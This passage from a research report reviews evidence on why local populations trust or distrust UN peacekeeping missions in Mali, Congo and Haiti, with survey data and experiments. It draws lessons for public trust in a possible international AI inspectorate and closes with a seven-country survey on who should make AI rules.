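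Good conduct may repair a reputation more slowly than Khadka and Gelot's theory implies. Peacekeepers credited better training and clearer rules for the decline in indiscriminate shooting, but civilians said it declined because the troops had retreated into their camps. Many interviewees had little or no direct contact with the mission and repeated what neighbours or relatives had told them. People therefore judge conduct partly by hearsay, and an incident can shape opinion long after the soldiers responsible have gone home. The mission's handling of road accidents was one clear exception. Its convoys had caused many accidents, and people accused the troops of leaving the injured at the roadside. After residents protested and shared videos on social media, the mission began to admit responsibility and pay compensation, and many interviewees noticed the change. *No Protection and No Trust*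 (2026), a conference paper on the missions in Congo and Somalia, describes a lack of trust on both sides, among peacekeepers as well as civilians.

### Contact and cultural distance

Contact had little effect on people's choices in Khadka and Gelot's experiment, but other researchers consider it central. The political scientist Séverine Autesserre, who has spent years observing how foreign peacebuilders live and work, argues that everyday habits such as ignoring local knowledge or acting morally superior make local people resent and resist them. Language is the most obvious barrier. Bove and Ruggeri (2018), in *Peacekeeping Effectiveness and Blue Helmets’ Distance from Locals*, repeat her examples: only 100 of the 1,700 UN police in Haiti in 2005 spoke French or Creole, and the UN mission in Congo took ten years to give its contingents translators.

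The two findings can both be true. Respondents given the description "interacts with civilians most of the time" don't learn whether the soldiers speak the language or listen to the answers, and a bad conversation may do more harm than none. But Autesserre herself acknowledged that the research on daily practice consisted of close observation in particular places and offered little statistical evidence that daily practice changes outcomes.

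Vincenzo Bove and Andrea Ruggeri set out to supply some. They measured how far peacekeepers differed from the host population in 21 UN missions between 1991 and 2015. Their measure is an average, weighted by how many troops each country sent:

D = Σ πₙ dₙ

Here πₙ is country n's share of the peacekeepers, and dₙ is its distance from the host country, for example in language, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 60% of a mission's troops come from a country at distance 0.2 and 40% from a country at distance 0.7, the mission's distance is 0.4. Bove and Ruggeri compared this number with monthly deaths, allowing for the size of the mission, the number of contributing countries and other factors.

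Greater distance in language and religion was associated with more killing. When religious distance rises from the 10th percentile to the 75th, the model's estimate of civilians killed each month rises from 4 to 42. Battle deaths show a similar pattern.

But missions with many troops from neighbouring countries also had more violence. Bove and Ruggeri attribute this to neighbours often having a stake in the conflict or a history with one of its parties, which makes local people doubt their impartiality. Together, the results favour peacekeepers who share the population's language or religion but come from a country that doesn't border theirs. Nomikos found something similar about African troops from outside the region. For an inspectorate, this suggests that residents may be most suspicious of the inspectors who understand the place best.

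None of this measures trust. Bove and Ruggeri count deaths and suppose that closer peacekeepers win more cooperation and so learn more about coming attacks, but they cannot tell from the deaths whether that happened. They also cannot rule out that some change in a war altered both the violence and the mix of countries willing to send troops. Civilian deaths were lower where the income gap between the peacekeepers' countries and the host country was larger, at 9 a month instead of 47 over the same range, a result that has little to do with cultural closeness. Bove and Ruggeri suggest that troops from countries with very different economies signal commitment, or that people see them as impartial.

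### When the UN's words and actions conflict

People's expectations of a mission come partly from the mission itself. In *UN Peace Operations and Conflicting Legitimacies* (2017), the political scientist Sarah von Billerbeck argues that the UN makes two conflicting promises. It promises to let the host country run its own affairs, which concerns the UN's conduct, and it promises security and other quick improvements, which are results. The UN often breaks the first promise to deliver the second.

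Her main case is Congo, where senior mission staff drew up a security plan for the east in 2008 with no input from Congolese officials, while the UN praised national ownership in its documents. One staff member called the general attitude "participation lite". In Liberia, UN police likewise set out to train 3,500 officers by 2007, at first in courses of only three months and with a curriculum that Liberians had done little to shape. UN guidance also described missions as short, though those in Congo and Liberia each lasted more than a decade.

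Von Billerbeck interviewed 13 Congolese officials, politicians and military officers in depth. Twelve thought the UN had failed or mostly failed to provide security, and eleven thought it had not included the Congolese enough. The mission had sacrificed one promise for the other and got little credit for either. Most of her Congolese interviewees said the UN's words and actions were inconsistent, and some called it hypocritical or theatrical. She concludes that such contradictions lower the UN's legitimacy overall.

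Inconsistencies in the mission's language probably do some damage, but the interviews cannot show how much. The interviewees were also angry about continuing violence, and there was no mission with equally poor results but more consistent language for comparison. Von Billerbeck also accepts that an organisation can break its principles without losing its legitimacy, as long as it does so rarely.

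Von Billerbeck found that ordinary Congolese judged the mission almost entirely by results and had little interest in procedures, which contradicts Khadka and Gelot. However, she learned this from journalists, academics, members of parliament and civil society representatives speaking on other people's behalf. Khadka and Gelot asked residents themselves but did not give them results to choose between. The procedures von Billerbeck studied, such as who takes part in decisions, are also much harder to see than a patrol, so a Congolese villager could ignore them and still care how soldiers behave in the street.

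### How the UN tells missions to gather local views

If people judge a mission's conduct against their own expectations, the mission has to find out what they expect. *Understanding and Integrating Local Perceptions in UN Peacekeeping* (2014), by the UN Department of Peacekeeping Operations, explains how. The department had studied its missions' practice in 2012 and 2013 and found that most peacekeepers thought local opinion was important but collected it haphazardly. It wanted missions to use what they learned to plan operations, spot threats to civilians, and change their own behaviour where criticism was justified.

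The cheapest way to learn local opinion is ordinary conversation with mayors, shopkeepers, taxi drivers and women fetching water. This gives early warning, but a handful of regular contacts can mislead a mission, deliberately or not. Long interviews produce more detail but can endanger the person interviewed if others find out. Focus groups need a skilled moderator who speaks the local language. At town hall meetings, the people who hold power locally may decide who attends and what they dare to say. Monitoring the local media costs little, but mostly shows what the elites who control them want people to think.

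Only surveys can show how common a view is or how it changes over time, but they are slow and expensive. The guidelines recommend that missions hire outsiders to collect the answers, partly because people may be more honest with someone who doesn't work for the mission. They also recommend combining methods, for example using interviews to discover the issues, focus groups to draft the questions and a survey to measure opinion. A surprising answer, such as someone reporting that they feel very safe with rebels nearby, is a reason to investigate further.

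People who tell a mission what they fear may expect it to act at once, and the UN Department of Peacekeeping Operations warns missions about raising hopes that they lack the capability to meet. By Khadka and Gelot's reasoning, unmet hopes could widen the gap between expected and observed conduct that asking people was meant to close. The department also expects governments in fragile countries to resist surveys early in a peace process, when they have little to show their people and might be rated badly.

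## The view that a strong mandate and enough means earn trust

A simpler view is that people near a conflict want protection and trust whoever provides it, so a body earns their trust if its mandate covers the problem that worries them most and it has enough capacity to deal with it. The UN's warning to missions about raising hopes they cannot meet fits this view.

### The case for results

Some of the best evidence comes from *Local Perceptions of UN Peacekeeping* (Trithart, 2023), which compares surveys about four UN missions. In early 2023, 23% of urban Malians were satisfied with the mission there, and 23% of Congolese had a good opinion of theirs. In the Central African Republic, 71% viewed the mission favourably in 2022, and in South Sudan, 88% agreed in 2023 that the mission was helping to bring peace and stability. Trithart, a researcher at the International Peace Institute, concludes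 that opinion depends above all on whether people think peacekeepers respond well to threats against civilians.

These numbers probably overstate the contrast. The missions commissioned the two favourable surveys, while independent researchers ran the other two. Khadka and Gelot's survey, which included their experiments on patrols and force, found that only a modest majority in South Sudan trusted the mission to protect civilians. A 2018 peace agreement between the warring parties had also made South Sudanese feel safer, and some may have credited the peacekeepers for that.

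Surveys about misconduct give the view more support. In Liberia in 2006, 22% of respondents said that some peacekeepers had raped women or children or encouraged prostitution among young girls, yet fewer than 2% rated the peacekeepers' conduct as poor. In a 2011 survey in Haiti's capital, people who had seen a peacekeeper steal, use unjust force, abuse women or pay for sex thought much less of the peacekeepers but were no less willing to cooperate with them. The researchers concluded that a mission seeking cooperation might gain more by providing security and relief than by preventing abuse, though this would not justify tolerating abuse.

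A stronger mandate can also widen the gap between what people expect of peacekeepers and what they see. Shahinian's (2022) master's thesis, *Assessing the Relationship Between the Use of Force and Local Perceptions*, examined the missions in Mali and Congo. She expected to find that using force had reduced local support for the missions, but she found more backlash when people thought the peacekeepers were holding back. Her explanation is that the Security Council's "robust" mandates, which allow force against groups that threaten civilians or a peace process, raise people's hopes without making the countries that supply the troops any more willing to risk their soldiers.

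If she is right, people might trust a modest body that keeps all its promises more than a stronger one that promises too much. But both missions she studied had robust mandates and unhappy hosts, so she had no modest mission to compare them with.

### Mali, 2013 to 2023

The Security Council created the UN mission in Mali, known as MINUSMA, in April 2013, after separatists and then jihadists had seized the north. It later had to support a 2015 peace agreement between the government and northern armed groups. The jihadists were not part of that agreement, and the mission had no mandate for counterterrorism. Almost from the beginning, then, the mandate did not cover what people wanted most, which was protection from the jihadists.

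The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, has polled Malians since 2012 in a survey called the Mali-Mètre. The survey covers Bamako and the regional capitals but not the countryside, where people were somewhat less hostile to MINUSMA. About half of Malians were satisfied with the mission in 2014, according to *Building Peace by Listening*, a Peace News article by the political scientist Stefano Costalli. In the Mali-Mètre of November 2016, 39% of respondents were satisfied.

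The army took power in a coup in August 2020 and tightened its hold in a second in May 2021. The new rulers quarrelled with France and brought in Russian fighters from the Wagner Group. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Mali-Mètre 2024* (2024) dates the sharp drop in satisfaction to the second year of military rule. The Security Council had not cut the mission's authorised number of troops, so a loss of means does not explain the timing well. By summer 2022, 75% of Malians told the polling network Afrobarometer that the country no longer needed the mission.

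Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Mali-Mètre 2023* (2023) found that 57% of its 2,295 respondents were dissatisfied with MINUSMA in February of that year. Of the dissatisfied, 72% complained that it did not protect people from armed groups, 42% that it was complicit with those groups, and 22% that it pushed up the cost of living. Trithart treats the 72% as a share of all Malians, but the pollsters asked only the dissatisfied respondents, so the figure is about 41% of everyone interviewed. Failure to protect people is still the most common complaint by a wide margin.

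The same poll raises a problem for this view. In most regions people thought insecurity had fallen in the past three months, and 71% of those who thought so attributed it to the Malian army's effectiveness. If trust simply followed results, the mission should have gained a little from the improvement, but the army got the credit, and 99% of respondents were satisfied with the security forces. How people judge a body depends partly on which results they attribute to it, and the government had a strong interest in who got the credit.

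Opinion was mostly more favourable in the northern regions, where many of the peacekeepers served. The table shows opinion there before and after the mission's expulsion. The pollsters interviewed only about 550 people across the five regions, so each figure is rough.

| Region | Satisfied with MINUSMA, February 2023 | In favour of its departure, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidal | 83% | no survey, for security reasons |
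| Taoudéni | 72% | about 50% |
| Gao | 60% | 76% |
| Timbuktu | 59% | 98% |
| Ménaka | 15% | 82% |

Ménaka fits the view best. Attacks there were increasing while the peacekeepers appeared to do little, and more than nine in ten residents felt unsafe going out alone at night. But northerners valued more than security. Across the north, 58% were satisfied with the mission, though only 7% named it among the forces they relied on for their safety. Jobs probably explain part of the difference. When the French force left, half the people in Kidal said the worst effect was lost jobs.

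In May 2023 the UN's human rights office reported that Malian troops and foreign fighters had killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura in March 2022. Mali's government accused the investigators of espionage. It had already been refusing many of the mission's requests to fly and patrol, which limited what the mission could do, and it then criticised the mission for achieving too little. On 16 June Mali's foreign minister told the Security Council that the mission must leave without delay. The Council ended the mandate two weeks later, and the mission closed in December.

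Hostile messaging contributed to opposition to the peacekeepers. Trithart reports that pro-Russian groups, which also spread Russian propaganda, organised many of the protests against the UN, and that UN officials said organisers had paid some protesters or promised to. Disinformation in Mali, Congo and the Central African Republic regularly claimed that peacekeepers worked with rebels. But this had been the second most common complaint in the Mali-Mètre since at least 2015, years before the Russian fighters arrived. The campaigns probably amplified an existing suspicion. A mission that had protected people well would have been harder to accuse of working with rebels.

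By January 2024, 92% of respondents favoured the departure. There is some reason to doubt such figures. Jihadists had been blockading Timbuktu since August, yet almost everyone interviewed there said they felt safe going out alone at night. In the whole sample of 2,055, only 13 people gave a reason for being dissatisfied with the security forces. Some respondents may have been repeating what it was safe to say, and others may sincerely have taken the government's side. Either way, opinion in Timbuktu swung too fast to reflect a considered judgement of the mission's work. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Mali-Mètre 2026* (2026) again found that people said security was improving, alongside strong worries about insecurity and shortages of fuel, electricity and water.

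Costalli and colleagues tested the importance of results more directly in May and June 2025. They asked more than 1,500 people in Gao and Mopti how far they would support a military intervention by the UN, the West African bloc ECOWAS, France or Russia, varying whether it reduced violence and whether its troops behaved with integrity or committed abuses. Effectiveness raised support sharply, while abuse caused it to collapse. Effectiveness could not fully make up for abuse, which is hard to reconcile with the surveys from Liberia and Haiti. Respondents also preferred individual states to international organisations, and Russia to the UN, so support depended partly on who intervened. Costalli and colleagues report the direction of these effects but not their size. The experiment also did not vary what the interveners had promised, so it supports the claim about means but does not test the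 claim about the gap.

### Eastern Congo, 2013 to 2026

In Congo, the UN for a while had the means to keep its promise. In March 2013 the Security Council gave its mission there, MONUSCO, an Intervention Brigade with orders to "neutralise" armed groups. It was the first UN unit created for offensive combat. Together with the Congolese army, it defeated M23, the most powerful rebel group in the east, by the end of that year. Shahinian quotes researchers who assessed the mission in 2019 and said the victory gave MONUSCO "a moment of credibility" that benefited the entire mission.

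The moment passed because dozens of other armed groups remained. In 2013, twice as many people in the three eastern provinces trusted the army to keep them safe as trusted MONUSCO. By 2019, four times as many did. A study that year recorded a general complaint that the peacekeepers rarely reacted in time, even with a base nearby and a warning from a local network.

M23 took up arms again in late 2021 and captured the border town of Bunagana in June 2022. The peacekeepers could not stop it, and Guterres later said that the rebels were better equipped. In mid-July the president of Congo's senate told a crowd in Goma, the largest city in the region, that MONUSCO should pack its bags. On 25 July protesters stormed the mission's premises in Goma, and the unrest spread to Butembo, Uvira and other towns. More than 30 people died, including several UN personnel. The senate president had encouraged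 the protests, but people had already protested repeatedly after attacks that the mission failed to prevent.

On 31 July, peacekeepers returning from leave opened fire at the border post of Kasindi and killed at least two people. The UN condemned the shooting the same day and detained the soldiers. The mission remained unpopular despite this quick response. In January 2023, 67% of Congolese wanted MONUSCO to leave and 24% wanted it to stay, and opinion was much the same in North Kivu, the province around Goma where the mission had one of its main bases. One shooting is a small test of accountability, though, and many Congolese had already formed their opinion of the mission before it.

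In surveys from 2018 and 2019, Congolese who had direct contact with MONUSCO thought better of its ability to provide security, but these opinions soon faded when the peacekeepers moved on. This suggests that people quickly take a body's capacity into account, but support that fades so soon looks more like a judgement of present usefulness than trust in an institution.

President Félix Tshisekedi asked the UN in September 2023 to speed up the mission's withdrawal. A few weeks earlier, government soldiers had killed dozens of people in Goma to prevent another protest against the mission. The Security Council agreed to withdraw the peacekeepers in stages, and they left South Kivu by the end of June 2024. The government then paused the rest of the withdrawal because the fighting in North Kivu had worsened. In January 2025 M23, with Rwanda's support, captured Goma while the UN still had troops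 there. In February it took Bukavu, the capital of South Kivu. In December 2025 the Council extended the mission until 20 December 2026 and asked it to help with a ceasefire.

Congo's government therefore went from demanding a faster exit to accepting an extension, although the mission had become no better at stopping M23. The government seems to have compared keeping the mission with having none, as another government might do with an inspectorate it disliked. It's harder to know whether residents also changed their minds, because M23 now controls much of the area where pollsters would have to survey them.

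### Haiti and the cholera outbreak

The UN mission in Haiti lost trust over a cholera outbreak that had little to do with its power to protect. The outbreak began in October 2010, in a country with no record of the disease in the previous century. The first cases appeared downstream from a camp of Nepalese peacekeepers near Mirebalais, where sewage had reached a tributary of the country's main river. Some 800,000 people fell ill over the following years, and about 10,000 died.

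The UN at first denied that the camp was responsible. When protesters attacked peacekeepers in the northern city of Cap-Haïtien in November 2010, the mission suggested that the violence was political, since an election was approaching. In May 2011 a panel appointed by Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, found that human activity had contaminated the tributary with a South Asian strain, but it blamed a combination of circumstances and no particular group. In 2013 the panel's members named people associated with the camp as the most likely source.

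Lawyers for 5,000 victims had asked the UN for compensation in November 2011. The UN refused in February 2013, saying that the claims would require a review of political and policy matters. The victims then sued in New York, where the courts held in 2015 and again on appeal in 2016 that the UN was immune. The treaty that gives the UN this immunity also requires it to provide a way to settle private claims, but the UN never set up the claims commission described in its agreement with Haiti, so the victims had nowhere else to take their claims.

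In 2016 Philip Alston, an independent expert who reported to the UN on extreme poverty, called this position morally unconscionable and legally indefensible. Ban apologised to Haitians that December, saying the UN had not done enough about the outbreak, and proposed a $400 million programme to fight cholera and support its victims. Donors funded only a small part of it. The mission left in October 2017.

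More troops or a stronger mandate would not have prevented any of this. Safe latrines would have been cheap, and the UN could have admitted its role years earlier without more soldiers. The UN lacked a procedure that obliged it to answer for harm. An inspectorate could be in the same position if, for example, one of its staff leaked a company's model and the treaty protected the inspectorate from being sued.

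Haiti seems to have no series of polls like the Mali-Mètre, so it's unclear how much the outbreak reduced trust. Surveys from 2023, when gangs controlled much of the capital, give an indirect measure. In August, 63% of Haitians wanted a foreign force to intervene, but only 29% of those supporters, or about 18% of everyone asked, wanted one like the old UN mission. Cholera cannot explain all of the reluctance to bring that mission back, because it also had a record of sexual abuse and deadly raids. Some people wanted it back despite the harm it had done. Trithart quotes a woman who had been raped by a peacekeeper and still wanted the mission to return, because the country had been stable.

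### Why host countries trust the UN less

Three missions are too few to show whether peacekeeping generally lowers trust in the UN. *Measuring Success from Below* uses data on 25,196 respondents from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. People in countries with an active peacekeeping operation had significantly less confidence in the UN and were more likely to want its forces held accountable. Confidence was lower where missions were larger. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for ideology and for "confidence extrapolation", the habit of trusting or distrusting international bodies as one does national ones. *The social legitimacy of international organisations* (2014) tests that habit as an explanation for confidence in the UN, along with how well the UN represents people's interests and how well it performs.

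If trust in the UN is lower in countries with peacekeepers, that does not show that peacekeepers destroy trust. The UN sends missions to countries at war, and larger missions to worse wars, and people in those countries have reasons to distrust the UN before peacekeepers arrive. As an invented example, suppose that 50% of people in peaceful countries trust the UN, that 30% in countries at war do, and that a mission raises trust by five points. A comparison of countries with and without missions would then show 35% against 50%, and a helpful mission would appear to have lowered trust by 15 points. This selection problem affects any study that compares countries in this way.

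The countries covered by such surveys are also unusual. The Global Observatory's *Do People Trust the UN?* (2023) found that confidence in the UN was low in Cyprus, Lebanon, Iraq, Libya and several other countries that have hosted UN operations, but the 2017–2022 surveys did not cover the countries with the larger missions. Confidence in the UN has been low across the Middle East since at least the 1990s, for reasons that may have little to do with peacekeepers. The survey question is also about the UN as a whole, so a Lebanese respondent may be thinking of the Security Council's record on Israel, while the researchers count the answer against the peacekeepers at the border.

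A comparison within countries avoids some of these problems. In *Local Impact, Global Trust?*, Binder and Heinzel matched people's answers to where peacekeepers were based, and weighted respondents so that those near a base resembled those far away on measured personal characteristics. People near peacekeepers still had substantially less confidence in the UN. The gap was concentrated among those who worried about a conflict in their country, and people elsewhere with the same worry showed no similar pattern. Binder and Heinzel take this as a sign that residents hold the UN responsible for the conflict.

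That fits the idea of a gap between promise and means, because people would hardly blame a body they had never expected to help. But bases are usually close to the fighting, and weighting cannot remove unmeasured differences, such as what a family has lived through. The result also conflicts with many surveys that Trithart collected, in which people who lived near peacekeepers or met them often thought better of the mission. Some of this disagreement may disappear once the questions are separated, because someone can be glad of the local patrol and still blame the UN for a war that never ends.

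### Effects on national institutions

A body can also change how much people trust their own institutions. Many governments would care about this more than about the body's own popularity. Ansorg, Bakaki and Di Salvatore, in *Rebuilding trust in national police* (2026), studied whether UN police in Mali, who trained the national police and went on patrol with them, improved the reputation of Mali's police. They used Afrobarometer surveys from 2002 to 2017 and compared districts that received UN police with districts that did not, before and after the mission arrived. Their method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as

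effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Here T₀ and T₁ are trust levels in districts with UN police before and after deployment, and C₀ and C₁ are the levels in the other districts over the same period. If trust rose from 55% to 60% in the first group and fell from 55% to 47% in the second, the estimate would be 5 − (−8), or 13 percentage points.

Ansorg and colleagues also found a 13-point difference, though the percentages in the example are invented. People in districts with UN police were 31 points more likely to feel safe from crime and violence. Among those who had asked the police for help, the share who found it easy to get was also 31 points higher. People thought the police were less corrupt, but the number who reported paying bribes did not drop significantly, so the police's image may have improved more than their behaviour.

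By contrast, people felt less safe where UN soldiers were present and, on one of two measures, trusted the police less. Trust rose with the number of UN police and fell with the number of troops. This counts against the idea that more means bring more trust, since most of a mission's means are soldiers. The UN police seem to have helped through the kind of work they did, such as regular foot patrols with Malian forces through the market in Konna, a town where there had been heavy fighting.

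The method assumes that trust would have moved in parallel in both groups without the mission. To check this, Ansorg and colleagues showed that trust had followed similar trends before 2013, and that matching districts on earlier violence and trust did not change the result. UN police also had no detectable effect on trust in the president, parliament, parties or traditional leaders, as one would expect if the training and joint patrols were responsible. But UN troops served nearly everywhere that UN police did, so the effect is that of police with soldiers to protect them. The 31-point increase in feeling safe is also surprisingly large, given that 77% of all respondents said they felt safe.

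The data end before the coups, but they show that Malians' satisfaction with the UN mission was already falling while its police were raising trust in another institution. A verification body could likewise strengthen a national AI regulator by working with it and get little credit for doing so.

The effect may not last if the outsiders stay too long. In *Trust the hand that protects you*, Di Salvatore (2022) studied Liberia, where a UN mission stayed from 2003 to 2018. In counties that had hosted peacekeepers, people had a 57% chance of trusting the president, compared with 37% elsewhere, and a 30% chance of trusting the police, compared with 24%. But the longer the peacekeepers had stayed, the smaller the president's advantage, perhaps because a long stay suggested that the government could not manage alone. Trust in the president was also lower where violence had returned after peacekeepers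 arrived, so a government may lose trust if it invites a mission that fails. Afrobarometer's first Liberian survey came five years after the mission began, so Di Salvatore couldn't check whether the counties differed beforehand.

### More means, a narrower promise or better accountability

People disagree about what would have kept trust in these cases. The defeat of M23 in 2013 is the best argument for more means. It won credibility for a UN mission that had little, but that credibility faded as other groups went on killing. The victory may also have hurt trust later, because it proved that the UN could beat a rebel army, which made its later inaction look deliberate.

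A mission that promised less would lose less trust, and UN officials often propose that missions explain more clearly what they cannot do. Trithart doubts that this would help, because people who want protection and are told not to expect it may reasonably ask why the peacekeepers are there. Jaïr van der Lijn, who led a 2019 assessment of the mission in Mali, similarly thought that Malians understood the mandate better than officials assumed and disagreed with it. Both objections concern missions that cut back their promises after arriving, so they don't show how people would receive a body that promised little from the start, such as one that only observed and reported.

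Better accountability would have mattered most in Haiti. It helped the African Union mission in Somalia after its road accidents, but it would have done less in Mali or Congo, where people mainly complained about attacks by armed groups. People may therefore want a body both to answer for harm it causes and to have the means to prevent harm by others, in which case one can't replace the other.

UN budget cuts may soon allow a test of whether means affect trust. In October 2025 the UN announced that it would withdraw about a quarter of its peacekeepers for lack of money. Researchers could interview the same people before and after the cuts, in places that lost troops and places that did not, to see whether trust fell where the mandate stayed the same but the means shrank. The selection problem would return if the cuts followed the level of danger rather than the budget.

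A survey experiment could test whether a mission's promise affects how people judge its failure. Respondents would read about two missions that fail to stop the same attack, one that had promised to protect the town and another that had promised only to report what happened. If people care only about results, they should rate both equally badly, but if they also care about the gap between promise and result, they should rate the second mission higher. The same experiment could vary whether a mission that had harmed residents admitted it at once, after six years or never. Researchers could also compensate communities for a real harm in random order and compare trust between those already paid and those still waiting.

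## The view that national politics decides, tested by surveys on AI oversight

Both of those tests assume that people judge a body by what it promises and does. Opinion in Timbuktu swung after Mali's government expelled the UN mission, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Sceptics think such swings are close to normal, because people who know little about international bodies take their opinions from national politics. If they are right, an AI verification body could be fair, visible and well equipped and still lose public support wherever the government opposed it.

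### Where borrowed opinions come from

*Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2020) cites polls from 2011 in which 95% of people in Germany, Britain and the United States had heard of the UN and 85% had heard of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Far fewer people know how these organisations reach decisions or what their policies achieve. Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists at Stockholm University, think that people who lack this knowledge look for a shortcut, such as the opinion of a leader they trust. Researchers call a message that serves as such a shortcut a cue.

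People may also use trust in their own government as a shortcut for judging international bodies, through the confidence extrapolation that researchers also had to allow for in countries with peacekeepers. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025), in *Public opinion and international organizations*, review studies in which people who trusted their government also tended to trust the European Union (EU), the WTO and the UN. They may extend that trust to the bodies their government belongs to, or some people may simply be more trusting than others. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A few researchers expect the opposite, that people with a bad government view outside bodies more favorably.

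The same review describes work by Koru and Mutz, who surveyed the same Americans five times over several years. Respondents' opinions of international organisations were stable, but they rarely distinguished one organisation from another. Koru and Mutz also made up some organisations and found that Republicans thought them more liberal when they were described as "international" rather than "national", whatever the organisations did. An international AI inspectorate would probably have the same reputation among Republicans from the start. Average support for international organisations did not fall over the years, but the gap between Republicans and Democrats widened.

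### What praise and criticism do

Dellmuth and Tallberg measured the influence of cues in a January 2015 experiment with almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents read a sentence about an international organisation, for example that their government criticised it for being highly undemocratic, and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. They did this for four organisations in turn. The sentence had 12 versions, which varied the speaker (the respondent's government, most civil society organisations, or the organisation itself), whether the speaker praised or criticised the organisation, and whether the subject was democracy or problem-solving. A control group rated the organisations without reading any of these sentences.

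Praise from civil society organisations raised confidence by 0.356 points. Governments were about as persuasive, although Dellmuth and Tallberg had expected people to discount them as interested parties. Criticism affected confidence more than praise did, and it made little difference whether the message was about democracy or problem-solving.

An organisation's praise of itself had no detectable effect on confidence. Confidence fell when respondents were told that the organisation had admitted its own failings, and the fall was not clearly smaller than when a government accused it. This suggests that an inspectorate could reduce confidence in itself by admitting its mistakes. But respondents learned of the failings only through the admission, whereas many Haitians already blamed the peacekeepers' camp for the cholera outbreak. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the UN would have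 done better to stay silent in Haiti.

These messages influenced people more often when they concerned the UN, the WTO or the International Monetary Fund (IMF) than when they concerned the EU or the North American trade bloc. They also worked better in Germany and Britain than in the United States, as Dellmuth and Tallberg report in *Communication by Global Elites*, a chapter of their book *Legitimacy Politics* (2023). They suspect that Americans listen more to politicians at home. This fits other research showing that people respond most to leaders of their own party, especially in the United States.

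Governments can also use this influence to defend an organisation. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues, whose work Dellmuth and Tallberg summarise, found that the IMF's member states defended it more often than they blamed it. The researchers argue that scapegoating an organisation makes cooperation inside it harder. A state that never joined an AI inspectorate would have less cooperation to lose, so it could probably criticise the inspectorate more freely. In experiments in Brazil, Germany and the United States, people adjusted their view of an organisation towards what other citizens thought of it, particularly when those citizens were united in a negative view. Hostility that begins with a government could therefore spread to people who never heard the government's criticism.

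### What people make of the body itself

If people took their whole opinion of an international body from leaders, a plain fact about the body would hardly change it. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested this in autumn 2016 with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Respondents read one favourable statement, such as that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Statements about good effects on democracy within countries raised confidence by 0.528 points, efficient decision-making by 0.460 and open meetings by 0.425. An equal say in decisions, the statement closest to impartiality, had the smallest effect, at 0.256 points. On military conflict, only the statements about democracy and open meetings had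 a clear effect, and on climate change none did.

These effects are about as large as the effect of praise from civil society, measured on the same scale, though the countries and years differ. The strong claim that leaders decide everything therefore looks wrong. But the researchers here gave respondents the facts directly, and in ordinary life someone has to pass them on. Who does so matters a good deal, because people ignored an organisation's praise of itself but believed almost the same words from civil society groups. An inspectorate with excellent procedures might therefore need someone else to tell the public about them.

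Dellmuth and Tallberg then compared several properties at once in a May 2019 conjoint experiment with 2,048 Americans and 2,044 Germans, which they describe in another chapter of the book, *Communication about Authority and Purpose*. People rated their confidence in invented organisations on a scale from 1 to 9. The table shows how much each property changed their ratings.

| Property of the organisation | United States | Germany |
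|---|---|---|
| Extensive instead of limited power over member countries | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Decision-making public instead of confidential | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| Citizens have a say, instead of only powerful countries | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| Benefits all countries equally instead of some more than others | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| Solves most important problems instead of few | +0.29 | +0.39 |

Respondents had somewhat less confidence in an organisation with extensive power, but "some power" did not reduce their confidence. A verification body needs considerable power, since inspectors who must ask permission for everything will find little. The results suggest that the public would accept this in exchange for openness and a voice. Openness here meant openness about how the body makes decisions, which it could offer while still keeping a company's secrets.

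The organisation's purpose also affected confidence. Americans had 0.31 points less confidence in an organisation that combats climate change than in one that ensures peace and security, and Republicans and Democrats disagreed about most purposes. AI safety was not among the purposes tested. A body that presents itself as protecting security would probably divide Americans less than one that seems to regulate an industry, but nobody has tested that here. Even together, the organisation's properties had a limited effect on Americans' confidence, which ranged from about 4.3 for the least attractive design to about 6 for the most attractive.

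National loyalty also affects how people judge facts about an international body. Americans thought less of the International Court of Justice when a Chinese judge cast the deciding vote, while British opinion did not change. Arias and Hulvey, in a study that Dellmuth and Tallberg review, found that Chinese leadership of UN bodies lowered the UN's legitimacy in both Brazil and France, and that American leadership had a weaker effect. Since neither country is a superpower competing with China, rivalry can't be the whole explanation. Some people may dislike the idea of any great power capturing the UN.

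### Seven countries on who should make AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran the largest test for AI, surveying 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Support for regulation was high in every country, averaging 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. Respondents then compared nine pairs of invented proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied at either the national or the international level.

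People chose international proposals 2.9 percentage points more often than national ones. The gap was 5.0 points for warfare, 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. The table gives the differences by country, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Country | International over national | Safety over innovation | Government over firms |
|---|---|---|---|
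| South Africa | +7.0 | +14.2 | −3.0* |
| India | +5.4 | +3.0* | +1.6* |
| Brazil | +4.6 | +9.3 | −2.6 |
| Germany | +4.2 | +21.0 | +5.7 |
| United Kingdom | +3.4 | +22.2 | +5.2 |
| United States | +0.4* | +16.8 | +2.8 |
| China | −4.0 | +1.3* | +10.5 |

An average gap of 2.9 points is easy to overrate. The two proposals differed on this feature in about 57% of the pairs, so the share of people who took the international proposal when the other was national is roughly

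½ + 0.029 / (2 × 0.57) ≈ 0.525

In other words, about 52 or 53 people in 100 chose the international proposal. In China, about 46 did. Across all seven countries, 61 in 100 chose the proposal that put safety over innovation. Respondents picked the proposal shown first 55.8% of the time, so its position on the screen swayed them more than whether its rules were international. Lundgren and Tallberg balanced the positions, so this habit doesn't distort the averages, but it does suggest that many people had no firm view. The preference for international rules was nearly 3 points stronger when a topic came last in the survey than when it came first.

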